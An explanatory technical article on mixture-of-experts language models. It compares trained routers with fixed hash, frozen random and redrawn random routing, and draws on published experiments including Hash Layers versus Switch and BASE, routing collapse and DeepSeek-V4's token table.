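# Fixed and learned routing in mixture-of-experts models

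## How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network, now usually a language model, that contains many parallel sub-networks called experts. A router selects a few of them to run on each piece of text. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) traces the idea back to 1991. The form that language models use today comes from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017), a Google Brain paper whose largest model had 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in its experts. The design is attractive because a model can be made larger without a matching increase in computation. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each word or word piece, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026).

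In most mixture-of-experts models, the router's weights are trained along with the rest of the model. A designer can instead fix the assignment in advance, for example by always sending the same word to the same expert, or choose it at random. Some of these untrained rules work nearly as well as a trained router.

### From text to hidden states

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its token ID, its number in a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies have tens of thousands of entries; *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) used one with 30,008. If "bank" is a single token, it has the same ID in "river bank" and "bank loan".

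The model looks up the token's ID in a table to get a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. In the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the hidden state has 768 entries, and each of the twelve layers changes it. Partway through the layers, "bank" has a different hidden state near "river" than near "loan", though its ID is the same.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets the hidden state at one position take in information from the hidden states at earlier positions, in proportions that the model computes from the hidden states. Only attention moves information between tokens.

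The other part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In one of the models that Shazeer and colleagues trained, the vector goes from 512 entries to 1,024 and back, which takes about a million parameters. Recent models tend to use three matrices. Two of them each expand the hidden state, the network multiplies the two results entry by entry, and the third matrix shrinks the product.

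### The layer equation

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves attention alone and replaces the single feed-forward network with N of them side by side. They usually have the same shape but separate parameters. For each token, k of the N run. The standard layer, as Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, write it, starts with the scores:

z = hW

Here h is the hidden state and W is the router's matrix, with one column per expert. Each expert's score is the dot product of h with that expert's column, so it is high when the two vectors point the same way. The layer keeps the k highest scores. Call that set of experts T. A softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, then gives the gate weights, and the output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

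gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with i and j both in T

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), with i in T

A toy example has four experts, k = 2 and a hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, 1). All the values are made up.

| Expert | Column of W | Score | Runs? | Gate weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | yes | 0.73 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.8 | no | none | none |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.0 | yes | 0.27 | (−1, 2) |
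| 4 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.5 | no | none | none |

Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so expert 1 gets 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73 of the weight and expert 3 gets the remaining 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (−1, 2) = (0.46, 0.54). The layer computes scores for experts 2 and 4 but does not run them on this token.

Some models, including the version NVIDIA describes, apply the softmax to all N scores before selecting the experts. In the toy case, the same two experts would run, but their weights would be 0.61 and 0.22, which no longer add up to one.

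The router is much smaller than the experts it selects. In the GPT-2-sized model that Mohamud and colleagues trained, with eight experts in each of twelve layers, W accounts for about 74,000 of the model's 521 million parameters. The router's share is larger in models with very many small experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, count 8.4 million router parameters in a model with 1,024 experts per layer, about a tenth of the total.

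### What training can teach the router

Training uses gradients. For each parameter, the training software computes how the prediction error would change if that parameter moved slightly, then moves it in the direction that lowers the error.

This procedure gets no useful gradient from the selection of experts. In the toy case, raising expert 4's score from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves experts 1 and 3 selected and the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. If the score rises past 1.0, expert 4 replaces expert 3 and the output jumps. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative of the layer into a part that runs through the gate weights and a part that runs through the choice of experts. The choice is constant except at the points where it flips, where it has no derivative. Standard training drops the second part and treats the selected experts as given.

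What remains is the gate weights. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, work out their effect exactly for the layer above. If expert j ran, a small rise in its score changes the output at the rate

gⱼ (Eⱼ(h) − y)

Raising expert j's score moves the output from the current mix toward what expert j produced, and the output moves faster the more weight the expert already has. For expert 1 in the example, the rate of change is 0.73 × ((1, 0) − (0.46, 0.54)), or about (0.39, −0.39). If moving the output that way would improve the prediction, training raises expert 1's score for hidden states like this one. With k = 2, expert 3's score falls by the same amount.

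The rate is zero for experts 2 and 4. Training compares only the two experts that ran, so it provides no evidence on whether expert 4 would have done better than either. Taking the softmax over all four scores doesn't fix this. Expert 4's score then has a gradient, because raising it shrinks the other weights, but the calculation still doesn't include expert 4's output.

With k = 1, the layer equation cannot train the router, because a softmax over one score is always 1. Models that run a single expert therefore need the other form of the softmax, and even then they seem to perform worse. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) found in *Slicing and Dicing*, which covers over 2,000 training runs, that models with one active expert did worse than the trend for the other models. They suspect that with only one active expert, training cannot calibrate the experts' scores against one another.

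Selections change indirectly during training. The columns of W change, as do the hidden states as the layers below them learn, and eventually a different expert has the highest score. Shazeer and colleagues also added random noise to the scores, so that an expert just below the cutoff was sometimes selected. Zhao and colleagues draw the whole set of selected experts at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores.

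### Collapse

An expert is trained only on the tokens it processes, which creates a feedback loop. If expert 1 happens to get slightly more tokens than the others early in training, it improves faster. Because it is better, training raises its scores, and it gets even more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues observed their router settling on the same few experts in this way, an outcome usually called routing collapse.

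They trained a model with 256 experts, four of them active per token, with and without a balance loss, which is a penalty on uneven use of the experts. Without it, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load. An average expert in that model receives about 1.6% of tokens, so the busiest one received more than a quarter of them. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, was 39.8 without the balance loss and about 35.6 in the runs with one. Wael saw a more extreme imbalance in a small model with four experts and k = 1, where most layers were sending nearly all tokens to a single expert within 100 training steps.

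Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, offer a mechanical explanation of why the router keeps favouring the same experts. When an expert processes a token, the gradients for its column of W and for its own input matrices all lie along the hidden state h. The router and the expert therefore accumulate information about the same tokens. A new token that resembles those tokens gets a high router score and also strongly activates the expert. The paper reports the predicted correlation between score and activation in three released models, measured on the final tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles.

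Routers recover slowly from collapse. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse an idealized router with two experts, where the neglected expert has a steady advantage and should recover. Its recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting probability, so an expert at 0.1% takes roughly ten times as long as one at 1%. Both experts contribute at least a little to every output in this setting, but under top-k selection the neglected expert contributes nothing to most tokens, which can only slow its recovery further.

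Collapse can be partial, though. When Mohamud and colleagues trained their models with k = 2 and no balance loss, the first two layers came close to using only two of the eight experts, which made them nearly equivalent to ordinary feed-forward layers. Later layers spread the tokens more widely, and the model still predicted text well. A router that doesn't depend on how well the experts perform, such as a fixed table of token IDs, can't enter the feedback loop, because nothing an expert learns changes which tokens reach it.

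### The bar a sparse model has to clear

A model's loss on held-out text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the actual next tokens, and its perplexity is the exponential of that loss. If a model gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. Wael reports a loss of 1.5788 for a small mixture-of-experts model, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4.85. The perplexity is so low because the text consists of very simple stories. Perplexities are comparable only when the text and the vocabulary are the same.

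Comparing a sparse model with an ordinary, or dense, one requires two parameter counts. Total parameters are all those the model stores, and active parameters are those used to process one token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model with 30 billion total and about 3 billion active parameters, whose computation depends on the active count and whose memory use depends on the total, since every expert has to be loaded.

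*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) leaves the embedding parameters, the table that turns token IDs into vectors, out of the active count, while Wael includes them. This makes little difference in a large model, but Wael's model has 14.8 million active parameters with the embeddings and about 7.1 million without them.

A fair comparison for a sparse model is a compute-matched dense model, which has no experts and does the same amount of computation per token. Li and colleagues match the computation by making the experts narrower. If two experts run, each is half as wide as the dense feed-forward network, and if eight run, each is an eighth as wide. A sparse model that doesn't outperform the compute-matched dense model gains nothing from its extra memory. Wael's model did outperform it, with a perplexity of 4.85 against 5.23, averaged over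 three runs. A dense model with the same total parameters as Wael's did slightly better, at 4.76, but it does more computation per token.

Li and colleagues found that sparse models with 50 million or more active parameters often beat dense models even when badly configured, while those with 10 or 20 million consistently lost. Giving the small models 5 to 20 times more training data brought their results close to those of the 50-million models, so the obstacle seems to be total training compute. Wael's model beat a dense model despite being about as small as the ones that lost, perhaps because very simple stories take less learning. A routing rule that fails to beat a dense model in a small experiment may therefore have failed because the experiment was too small.

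### What the router contributes

Two recent experiments compare untrained routing rules with a trained router. Mohamud and colleagues got a perplexity of 26.7 with the trained router and 27.0 with a frozen one, for which they drew W at random once and never trained it. When they drew new random scores each time the model ran, perplexity rose to 34.6. Their dense model got 33.6, but it is a weak baseline because the parameter counts imply that each token in the sparse models passes through two full-sized experts, which is about twice the feed-forward computation.

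Ternovtsii and Bilak, who did match the computation, got worse results for the untrained rules. Their trained linear router scored 32.76 and the dense model 34.49, where lower is better. A frozen random router scored 35.03 and a fixed assignment by the token's position in the text scored 36.04, both worse than the dense model. These last two figures come from single runs, with 1,024 minimal experts per layer, whereas Mohamud and colleagues used eight large ones.

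In the experiment by Mohamud and colleagues, a frozen random router came within 0.3 points of the trained one. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's experiment, it did slightly worse than the dense model, which the trained router had beaten. If an untrained rule can do nearly as well as a trained router, what does the trained router contribute? And if the rule is a table that anyone can read before training starts, what can people see about the experts that they couldn't see before?

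## What counts as learned, fixed or random routing

Papers on routing use "deterministic" for several properties. In *Sparse MoE as the New Dropout*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply it to a hash table that assigns each token ID to an expert before training. They also apply it to their own frozen random router, because its weights stay the same when the finished model runs. By that standard, an ordinary trained router is deterministic too. They also claim that hashing makes the finished model's predictions inconsistent, which can't be right because the table never changes. The criticism does fit another method they discuss, which draws experts at random for every input.

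It helps to ask four separate questions about a routing rule:

1. What does the rule read: the token ID, the token's position, its hidden state, or a label on the text?
2. Does training adjust the rule's own parameters?
3. Can a given token's assignment change during training?
4. Does the same input always take the same route when the finished model runs?

A "given token" here means a single occurrence in a text, such as the word "bank" in a particular sentence. Researchers can save copies of a model during training, run each copy on that sentence, and compare which experts process the word.

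| Method | What the rule reads | Does training adjust the rule? | Can an assignment change during training? | Same route every time afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned top-k | Hidden state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash | Token ID | No | No | Yes |
| Frozen random | Hidden state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redrawn random | Nothing, or the hidden state through new random weights | No | Yes, at every step | No |
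| Label | Language, domain or owner of the text | No | No | Yes, if the label is the same |
| Self-Routing | Some entries of the hidden state | It has no parameters | Yes | Yes |

Only redrawn random routing has a "no" in the last column, so calling a method deterministic, meaning repeatable, does little to distinguish it from the others. Hash routing and frozen random routing, which people often group together, use different inputs and differ in whether assignments can change.

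### What the rule reads

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, proposed routing by token ID for language models. Their layer runs a single expert:

y = Eₜ(h), with t = table(token ID)

The choice of expert ignores context, but the expert still receives the hidden state h, so it can treat "bank" differently in different sentences. In the simplest version, called Random Hash, a random draw fills in the table before training, and routing involves no randomness after that.

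Roller and colleagues also tried tables indexed by the token's position, by the previous token, and by the current and previous tokens together. In another version, an ordinary language model first predicted the next token, and the table assigned an expert to that prediction. This rule is fixed as long as the predicting model doesn't change, but it still depends on context, because the prediction after "river bank" may differ from the prediction after "savings bank".

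Labels usually cover a whole text. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, use the name "tag routing" for a scheme in which each expert belongs to a task or domain and processes the examples with that tag. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, trained a model on Wikipedia in English, German, French and Italian and sent each language to a different expert. The name "hash routing" can mislead, because Muqeeth and colleagues use it for a scheme that gives each whole example a random expert and keeps it there. The word "bank" can then go to different experts in different examples, whereas hashing by token ID always sends it to the same expert.

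Mohamud and colleagues propose Self-Routing, which takes the expert scores directly from part of the hidden state, whereas learned routers and frozen random routers compute them from all of it. With eight experts and a hidden state of 768 entries, the last eight entries are the eight scores. This is equivalent to a frozen router whose matrix W has a single 1 in each column and zeros everywhere else. They argue that the routing still isn't fixed, because training can shape what the model puts in those entries. In their plots of trained models, tokens separate by expert more clearly in the routing entries than in other entries, although this partly follows from the definition, since the largest routing entries determine which experts run.

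Random routing can be redrawn in two ways. Mohamud and colleagues drew fresh random scores, so the choice of expert did not depend on the token. Fan and colleagues drew new router weights at each training iteration and applied them to the hidden state. Tokens with similar hidden states would tend to go to the same expert within one iteration, but the next draw would break up the grouping.

### How training moves tokens between experts

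*StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) measured how long token assignments keep changing under a learned router called BASE Layer. For each token in a held-out text, the paper recorded the last training step at which the token's expert differed from its final one. After 20% of training, 40.9% of tokens had not yet settled on their final expert. The share fell to 29.1% after 50% of training and 15.4% after 80%.

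The pattern also appears outside language models. *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that around the middle of training, an image model's learned router still differed from its final assignments for roughly 40% of inputs. *Grouter* (2026) compares neighbouring checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, and finds large changes in routing early in training and much smaller ones later. This is compatible with the late changes in BASE Layer, because small differences between neighbouring checkpoints can add up over the rest of the run.

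A frozen random router's assignments can also change during training. Freezing the router fixes W, but the scores hW still change whenever the hidden state h does. If a higher score for expert 1 would improve the prediction, the gradient passes back through W to h, and the layers below learn to produce a hidden state that points more in the direction of expert 1's column of W. Chen and colleagues describe their assignments as "implicitly optimized" for this reason. Fan and colleagues make the same point about token embeddings, which can adapt to a frozen router. Training can't change a hash table's assignments this way, because it can't change a word's ID.

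### The word "bank" under three rules

This example uses two sentences, "the river bank flooded" and "the savings bank closed", and a vocabulary of six words with these IDs: "the" 0, "river" 1, "bank" 2, "flooded" 3, "savings" 4 and "closed" 5. "River" and "savings" settle the meaning of "bank", and both come before it, where attention can use them. Each routing rule selects one of four experts, numbered 0 to 3. All the numbers are made up.

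The hash rule sends each token to the expert whose number is the token ID modulo 4, the remainder after dividing the ID by four. The tokens in the first sentence go to experts 0, 1, 2, 3 and those in the second to experts 0, 0, 2, 1. "Bank" goes to expert 2 in both sentences, during and after training. The rule also puts "savings" with "the", and "closed" with "river", only because their IDs leave the same remainder.

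For the frozen random router, suppose the hidden state has two entries and a single random draw sets the columns of W for experts 0 to 3 to (0.9, −0.3), (−0.4, 0.8), (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.7, −0.6). Each score below is again a dot product.

| Occurrence of "bank" | Hidden state | Expert 0 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "river", early in training | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −1.06 | 0 |
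| After "savings", early in training | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.78 | −0.08 | 0.40 | −0.94 | 0 |
| After "river", end of training | (0.2, 1.0) | −0.12 | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.74 | 1 |
| After "savings", end of training | (1.2, 0.2) | 1.02 | −0.32 | 0.34 | −0.96 | 0 |

W is the same in all four rows. Early in training, the two hidden states are similar and both occurrences of "bank" go to expert 0. By the end, the layers below have learned to produce different hidden states for the two meanings, and the river "bank" goes to expert 1. Running the finished model on these sentences again will give the same last two rows. A learned router could produce the same pattern, but its columns would also have changed during training.

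Under redrawn random routing, each occurrence of "bank" goes to one of the four experts with equal probability every time the model runs. An occurrence that means a river bank might go to expert 3 on one run and to expert 0 on the next two. Two occurrences go to the same expert a quarter of the time, whatever they mean. Over a long training run, each expert receives about a quarter of the occurrences that mean a river bank and a quarter of those that mean a savings bank.

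Something like the last two rows of the table happens in real models. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a trained model with 8,192 experts in total, 86% of the experts used for "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one. That result covers only one word in one model. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) uses a more general test, with pairs of sentences in which a word has either the same meaning or different meanings. If the routes differ more when the meanings differ, the routing depends on meaning. A token-ID hash would show no such difference, because it gives a word the same route in every sentence.

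### Rule, assignments and function

A routing rule is fixed if it sends the same input to the same expert throughout training. Assignments are fixed if each occurrence of a token goes to the same expert throughout training. An expert's function is fixed if it always gives the same output for the same hidden state.

A fixed rule produces fixed assignments only when training can't change the rule's input. Training can't change token IDs, positions or labels, but it can change hidden states. In the example, the hash rule and the frozen random router are both fixed, but only the hash rule always sends "bank" to the same expert.

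Fixed assignments still leave open what each expert learns to do. Expert 2 in the example receives every "bank" and nothing else, but its weights start at random values and change throughout training. With the same table, it may learn to separate riverbanks from savings banks, or it may add something useful to both while other layers distinguish them. The hidden states that reach expert 2 also change as the layers below learn, so its inputs change even though its assigned words stay the same.

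The shared expert in DeepSeek-V4 is an extreme case of fixed routing. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), every mixture-of-experts layer has a shared expert that runs on all tokens, in addition to the experts that the router chooses among. Because the shared expert receives every token, its assignments reveal nothing about what it does.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures which tokens each expert receives separately from what the expert does with them in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with learned routing. An expert scores higher on routing specialization when it receives a mix of tokens that is unusual for its layer, and higher on functional specialization when its output promotes an unusual set of words as predictions. Routing specialization appears in the early layers and strengthens in the middle layers, but functional specialization increases most sharply in the late layers. The two scores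 should rise at about the same depth if the tokens an expert received determined what it did.

### Hard cases

After training, a learned top-k router is a fixed rule, since the same text produces the same hidden states, scores and experts. But finding a token's route requires running the trained model up to that router's layer, whereas a hash table gives the route from the token ID alone, even before training begins.

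Even then, the route can vary for reasons outside the rule. Zhu (2026) found in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* that rounding differences can be enough to change it. The definition of "the same input" also matters in expert-choice routing, which Mohamud and colleagues tested alongside the usual kind. Each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens up to a limit, so whether it picks a given token depends on the other tokens' scores. A sentence may therefore take a different route when the computer processes it with other sentences.

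Randomness during training doesn't necessarily carry over to the finished model. Muqeeth and colleagues describe two learned routers that sample an expert during training and take the highest-scoring one afterwards. They also describe Adamix, which routes at random during training and then averages the parameters of all the experts into one, so the finished model has no experts to choose between. By contrast, the random method that Chen and colleagues criticize, introduced in *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021), draws experts at random both during training and in the finished model. The paper measures how much the model's predictions vary across 20 runs.

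Calling a router "frozen" can be misleading when only part of it is frozen. In *HyperRouter* (2023), a frozen network generates the router's weights from a trainable vector, so the weights change during training and the method counts as learned routing. Chen and colleagues freeze the router's weights but raise k, the number of active experts, during training. *HyperRouter* describes k in their method as starting at 2 and ending at N, the total number of experts. Raising k gives each token more experts even if its hidden state doesn't change. Once k equals N, every expert runs on every token and the router only sets the gate weights.

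A fixed routing rule can also be learned from training. Dai and colleagues let a router learn for the first 6,000 of their language models' 60,000 training steps. During those steps, they also trained a small second router to imitate it using only each token's embedding, then froze the small router and its embeddings. After that, each token ID always went to the same expert, so the frozen router could be written out as a table of token IDs, like a hash table but with entries chosen by training. Roller and colleagues built one of their tables in a related way, by grouping the embeddings of an already trained model and assigning each group an expert, but they completed the table before the new model's training began.

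DeepSeek-V4 has a learned router whose choices can lag behind the rest of the model. When the training loss suddenly jumps, the software temporarily switches to a mode called Anticipatory Routing, which selects experts using the model's parameters from some steps earlier but computes everything else with the current ones. The routing rule is still learned and expert assignments still change, but with a delay. DeepSeek reports that this made training more stable but does not fully explain why.

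### A fixed selection with learned weights

DeepSeek-V4 uses the routing just described in most of its layers, but the first three use a hash table instead. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model*, which documents a software version of the model, describes a table with one row for each token ID. Each row lists the six experts that are active for that token, and training doesn't change the table.

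The hidden state still matters in these layers, because it determines the gate weights. The layer computes scores as a learned router would, but uses them only to weight the six experts in the token's row. FlashInfer, a software library for running language models, gives the formula:

gᵢ = s(zᵢ) / Σⱼ s(zⱼ), with s(z) = √(ln(1 + eᶻ)) and i and j both in the token's row

With two experts instead of six, scores of 2 and 0 would give weights of about 0.64 and 0.36, while scores of 2 and −6 would give about 0.97 and 0.03. The second expert would still run with a weight of 0.03, but it would contribute almost nothing. The table shows which experts process "bank" but not their weights, which can differ between a river bank and a savings bank. In the original hash layer, the table is enough to know the weight, because the one expert it selects always has a weight of 1.

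The gate weights can matter even when the selected experts stay the same. *Beyond Routing* (2026) kept the six experts selected in the last mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an older model with learned routing, and changed only their weights. A learned reweighting lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by about 0.017. A separate check on 24 passages gave all the weight to one expert at a time. The expert with the largest original gate weight worked best in only 12.5% of cases, slightly below the one in six expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but it gives no evidence that the router gives the most weight to the most useful of the six.

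## Choosing experts by token identity

DeepSeek-V4's token table uses an idea that Roller and colleagues at Facebook AI Research presented at NeurIPS in 2021 as Hash Layers. Earlier evidence that it might work came from a learned router developed at the same laboratory. In *BASE Layers*, Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) examined which tokens the router sent to each expert and found that the current token was often a good predictor of the router's choice. One expert's most frequent tokens were numbers, and another's were possessives such as "his" and "their". They concluded that the router relied on "fairly superficial signals" and that simpler methods might be worth trying.

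If a learned router chooses experts mostly by token identity, a fixed table that maps each token to an expert can make similar choices without training. Roller and colleagues also saw a drawback in learned routing, because the tokens sent to each expert keep changing while the expert is still learning to process them.

### What a randomly filled expert can learn

In a hash layer, the token ID selects one expert, which then processes the hidden state h.

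The main experiments used a model with eleven decoder layers, the layers that produce the output text. In the seventh, 64 experts replaced the single feed-forward network. Each expert had about 8.4 million parameters, as many as the original network. Hashing assigned each expert an average of about 125 of the vocabulary's 8,008 tokens, so "bank" shared its expert's parameters with about 124 other tokens rather than with the whole vocabulary, as in the dense model.

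The 124 words that a random table assigns to an expert are unrelated. Suppose "bank" and "seven" share an expert. The hidden state carries the identity of the word, so some of the 4,096 entries in the expert's intermediate vector can respond to "bank" and others to "seven". It also carries context, so different entries can respond to a river bank and a savings bank. The attention layers and the other ten feed-forward networks, which process every token, can handle what words have in common.

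Baykal, Dikkala and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical View on Sparsely Activated Networks*, call the success of random hashing puzzling. They study how well a sparse network can approximate a smooth function, meaning one whose output changes little when its input changes little. If nearby inputs go to the same expert, that expert needs to fit only one small region. They prove that a network with this kind of routing can match a dense network's accuracy with far less computation per input. On synthetic data, such a network also beat one using a uniform random hash, which can send two nearly identical inputs to different experts.

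Hashing by token ID is less random than that, which may resolve the puzzle. It scatters different words across experts but sends every occurrence of "bank" to the same one. The hidden states of those occurrences probably resemble one another more than they resemble those of most other words, so many nearby inputs stay together.

### Hash Layers against Switch Transformer

The main competitor was Switch Transformer, a Google design from the same year. Its learned router sends each token to only the highest-scoring expert and multiplies that expert's output by the gate weight. Roller and colleagues trained both kinds of model for 100,000 updates on Reddit discussions, where the task was to generate a comment from the thread before it. They used the validation data to choose the strength of Switch's balance loss, which considerably affects its results.

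With experts in a single layer, the validation perplexities were as follows. The compute-matched dense model, with 222 million parameters, scored 24.90.

| Experts | Total parameters | Switch | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 348 million | 24.00 | 24.01 |
| 32 | 483 million | 23.79 | 23.58 |
| 64 | 751 million | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| 128 | 1.28 billion | 23.52 | 22.89 |

The hash model and Switch tie at 16 experts, but going from 16 to 128 improved the hash model by 1.12 points and Switch by only 0.48. Roller and colleagues suggest that which tokens share an expert matters more when there are few experts, so learning the assignment helps, while with many experts, many different assignments work. The results are equally consistent with a router being harder to train with 128 options than with 16.

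Each configuration has only one reported result, so a difference of about 0.05 could easily be chance. The hash model's advantage at 64 experts is harder to dismiss because it also appeared on a second dataset, a large collection of web text, books and news with a vocabulary of 51,200. There the hash model scored 26.99, Switch 27.41 and the dense model 28.85. The advantage remained after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) on a set of dialogue tasks, where the hash model scored 13.45, Switch 13.67 and the dense model 14.21.

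Switch did better than hashing when the experts were spread over more layers. With 16 experts in each of five layers, Switch scored 23.00 and the hash model 23.21. Both had 852 million parameters, about 100 million more than the models with 64 experts in one layer. The move to five layers improved Switch by 0.65 points but did not improve the hash model. Roller and colleagues attribute Switch's advantage to the small number of experts per layer, which is consistent with the tie at 16 experts in the table. Still, recent models usually have experts in most of their layers, so in this respect the five-layer arrangement is closer to current practice. With a weaker balance loss, however, Switch scored 23.19, practically the same as hashing.

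A deeper dense model with 755 million parameters scored 22.72, better than both 64-expert models, so neither sparse model made the best use of memory. But the dense model needed more computation for every token, and the appeal of the sparse models was their speed. The largest sparse model uses only 17% of its parameters to process any given input, according to ParlAI's *Which one is more important*, an announcement of the work on the website of Facebook's dialogue research software.

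### Hash Layers against BASE Layers

BASE, the learned router that Lewis and colleagues built, balances the experts by solving an assignment problem at each training step. It scores every token against every expert, then considers only assignments that give each expert the same number of tokens and picks the one with the highest total score. After training, each token goes to the expert with its highest score.

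Training at this scale spreads the experts across many machines. Neighbouring tokens on one machine usually come from the same text, so if each machine had to divide its own tokens equally among all experts, it would be hard for experts to specialize in particular subjects. Lewis and colleagues therefore shuffled tokens randomly between machines before solving the assignment problem, then sent each token to its assigned expert. A hash model sends tokens to their experts without shuffling them first.

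Roller and colleagues took the BASE code and settings and changed only the routing rule. Both models had 4.5 billion parameters, with 32 large experts in the middle of a 25-layer network. The hash model had lower validation perplexity throughout the 40,000 training steps, and it completed about 11% more updates per second because it skipped BASE's shuffle.

Roller and colleagues suggest different reasons for the early and late parts of the run. Hash experts can specialize from the start, while BASE still has to learn which tokens to send to each expert. Late in training, BASE became slightly unstable, presumably because tokens were still moving between experts. That guess has some support, since Dai and colleagues found that BASE assignments were still changing late in training.

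Roller and colleagues divided the expert parameters among three hash layers in a third model of the same total size. It did slightly better than the model with one hash layer. This is some evidence that hashing can work in several layers, but they did not test BASE in the same three-layer arrangement.

### What the table should read

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) describes hash routing as "highly reliant on the particular choice of hashing function". Roller and colleagues had tested a range of functions on the Reddit data, always with 64 experts of the same size in one layer, so the differences between their results come from how the table divided up the tokens.

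| What determines the expert | Validation perplexity | Improvement on the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Current token, balanced table | 23.16 | 1.74 |
| Current token, similar tokens spread apart | 23.17 | 1.73 |
| Current token, random table | 23.22 | 1.68 |
| Current token, similar tokens grouped | 23.90 | 1.00 |
| Previous token | 24.16 | 0.74 |
| Previous and current tokens together | 24.19 | 0.71 |
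| Predicted next token | 25.02 | −0.12 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 | −0.17 |

The main comparisons with Switch use the balanced table, which spreads frequent tokens among the experts. It performed barely better than a purely random table, so hashing's success on this data doesn't depend on constructing the table carefully.

As a sanity check, one model hashed tokens by position. It has more than three times the parameters of the dense model but does no better, so adding experts doesn't help if the rule divides the tokens badly. An expert assigned to certain positions can receive any of the 8,008 tokens in the vocabulary, so it must handle as wide a range of tokens as the dense model's feed-forward network while training on only a small fraction of the examples.

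Choosing experts by the previous token gives a little under half the improvement of choosing them by the current token. An expert that receives whatever comes after "river" handles a narrower range of contexts but still has to process many different words.

Surprisingly, a table that routes by pairs of tokens did a full point worse than one that ignores context, even though it can send "river bank" and "savings bank" to different experts. Roller and colleagues attribute this to the weak relevance of the previous token and the large number of possible pairs, about 64 million, or a million per expert. What one expert learns about "bank" after "river" doesn't help another expert that handles "bank" after "muddy". The single-token table sends every "bank" to the same expert, which can still separate the two meanings because it receives the hidden state.

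Roller and colleagues made the table that groups similar tokens by clustering the dense model's token embeddings with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a set number of centres. Perplexity rose to 23.90 with this table. It fell back to 23.17 when they instead divided the tokens in each of these clusters equally among all the experts.

Their explanation is that separate experts are most useful for fine distinctions, which arise between similar words. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" might need slightly different treatment, which is easier to learn if they don't share parameters. Learned routers tend to send similar tokens to the same expert, which could hurt their performance.

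Some of the 0.7-point difference may come from uneven load rather than token similarity. K-means ignores how often tokens occur, so some clusters probably received far more text than others, while the spread-out table divided each cluster equally among the experts. Separating similar tokens did not beat the random table, but it could hardly have helped much, because a random table with 64 experts already assigns two given tokens to different experts 63 times out of 64.

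The results of Dai and colleagues count more directly against the explanation. Their router learned a table early in training and then froze it, and this table grouped similar tokens. One expert's most frequent tokens were adjectives such as "high" and "free", and another's were conjunctions. Their model scored 19.28, against 19.63 for a hash layer with the same number of parameters. Their method also has a learned gate weight, which the hash layer lacks, so the grouping may not be the reason for the better score. But grouping similar tokens clearly doesn't always hurt performance, and the poor result with k-means may have more to do with those particular clusters.

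### Hashing on the next token

Roller and colleagues also trained a model whose table assigned experts based on the true next token, the one the model was supposed to predict. Its perplexity was 1.97. They call this rule an oracle because no usable model could follow it.

The number is low because the choice of expert leaks information about the next word. Suppose the text so far is "the river bank" and the next word is "flooded", one of about 125 tokens that the table assigns to expert 3. Expert 3 runs on "bank" only when one of those tokens comes next, so training can teach it to raise their probabilities and lower all the rest. Few of them make sense after "the river bank", so the remaining choice is easy.

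The leak can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the average uncertainty per token, which is 4.64 bits for the dense model and 0.98 bits for the oracle. A choice among 64 equally used experts can convey at most 6 bits, and here it removed about 3.7 bits of uncertainty.

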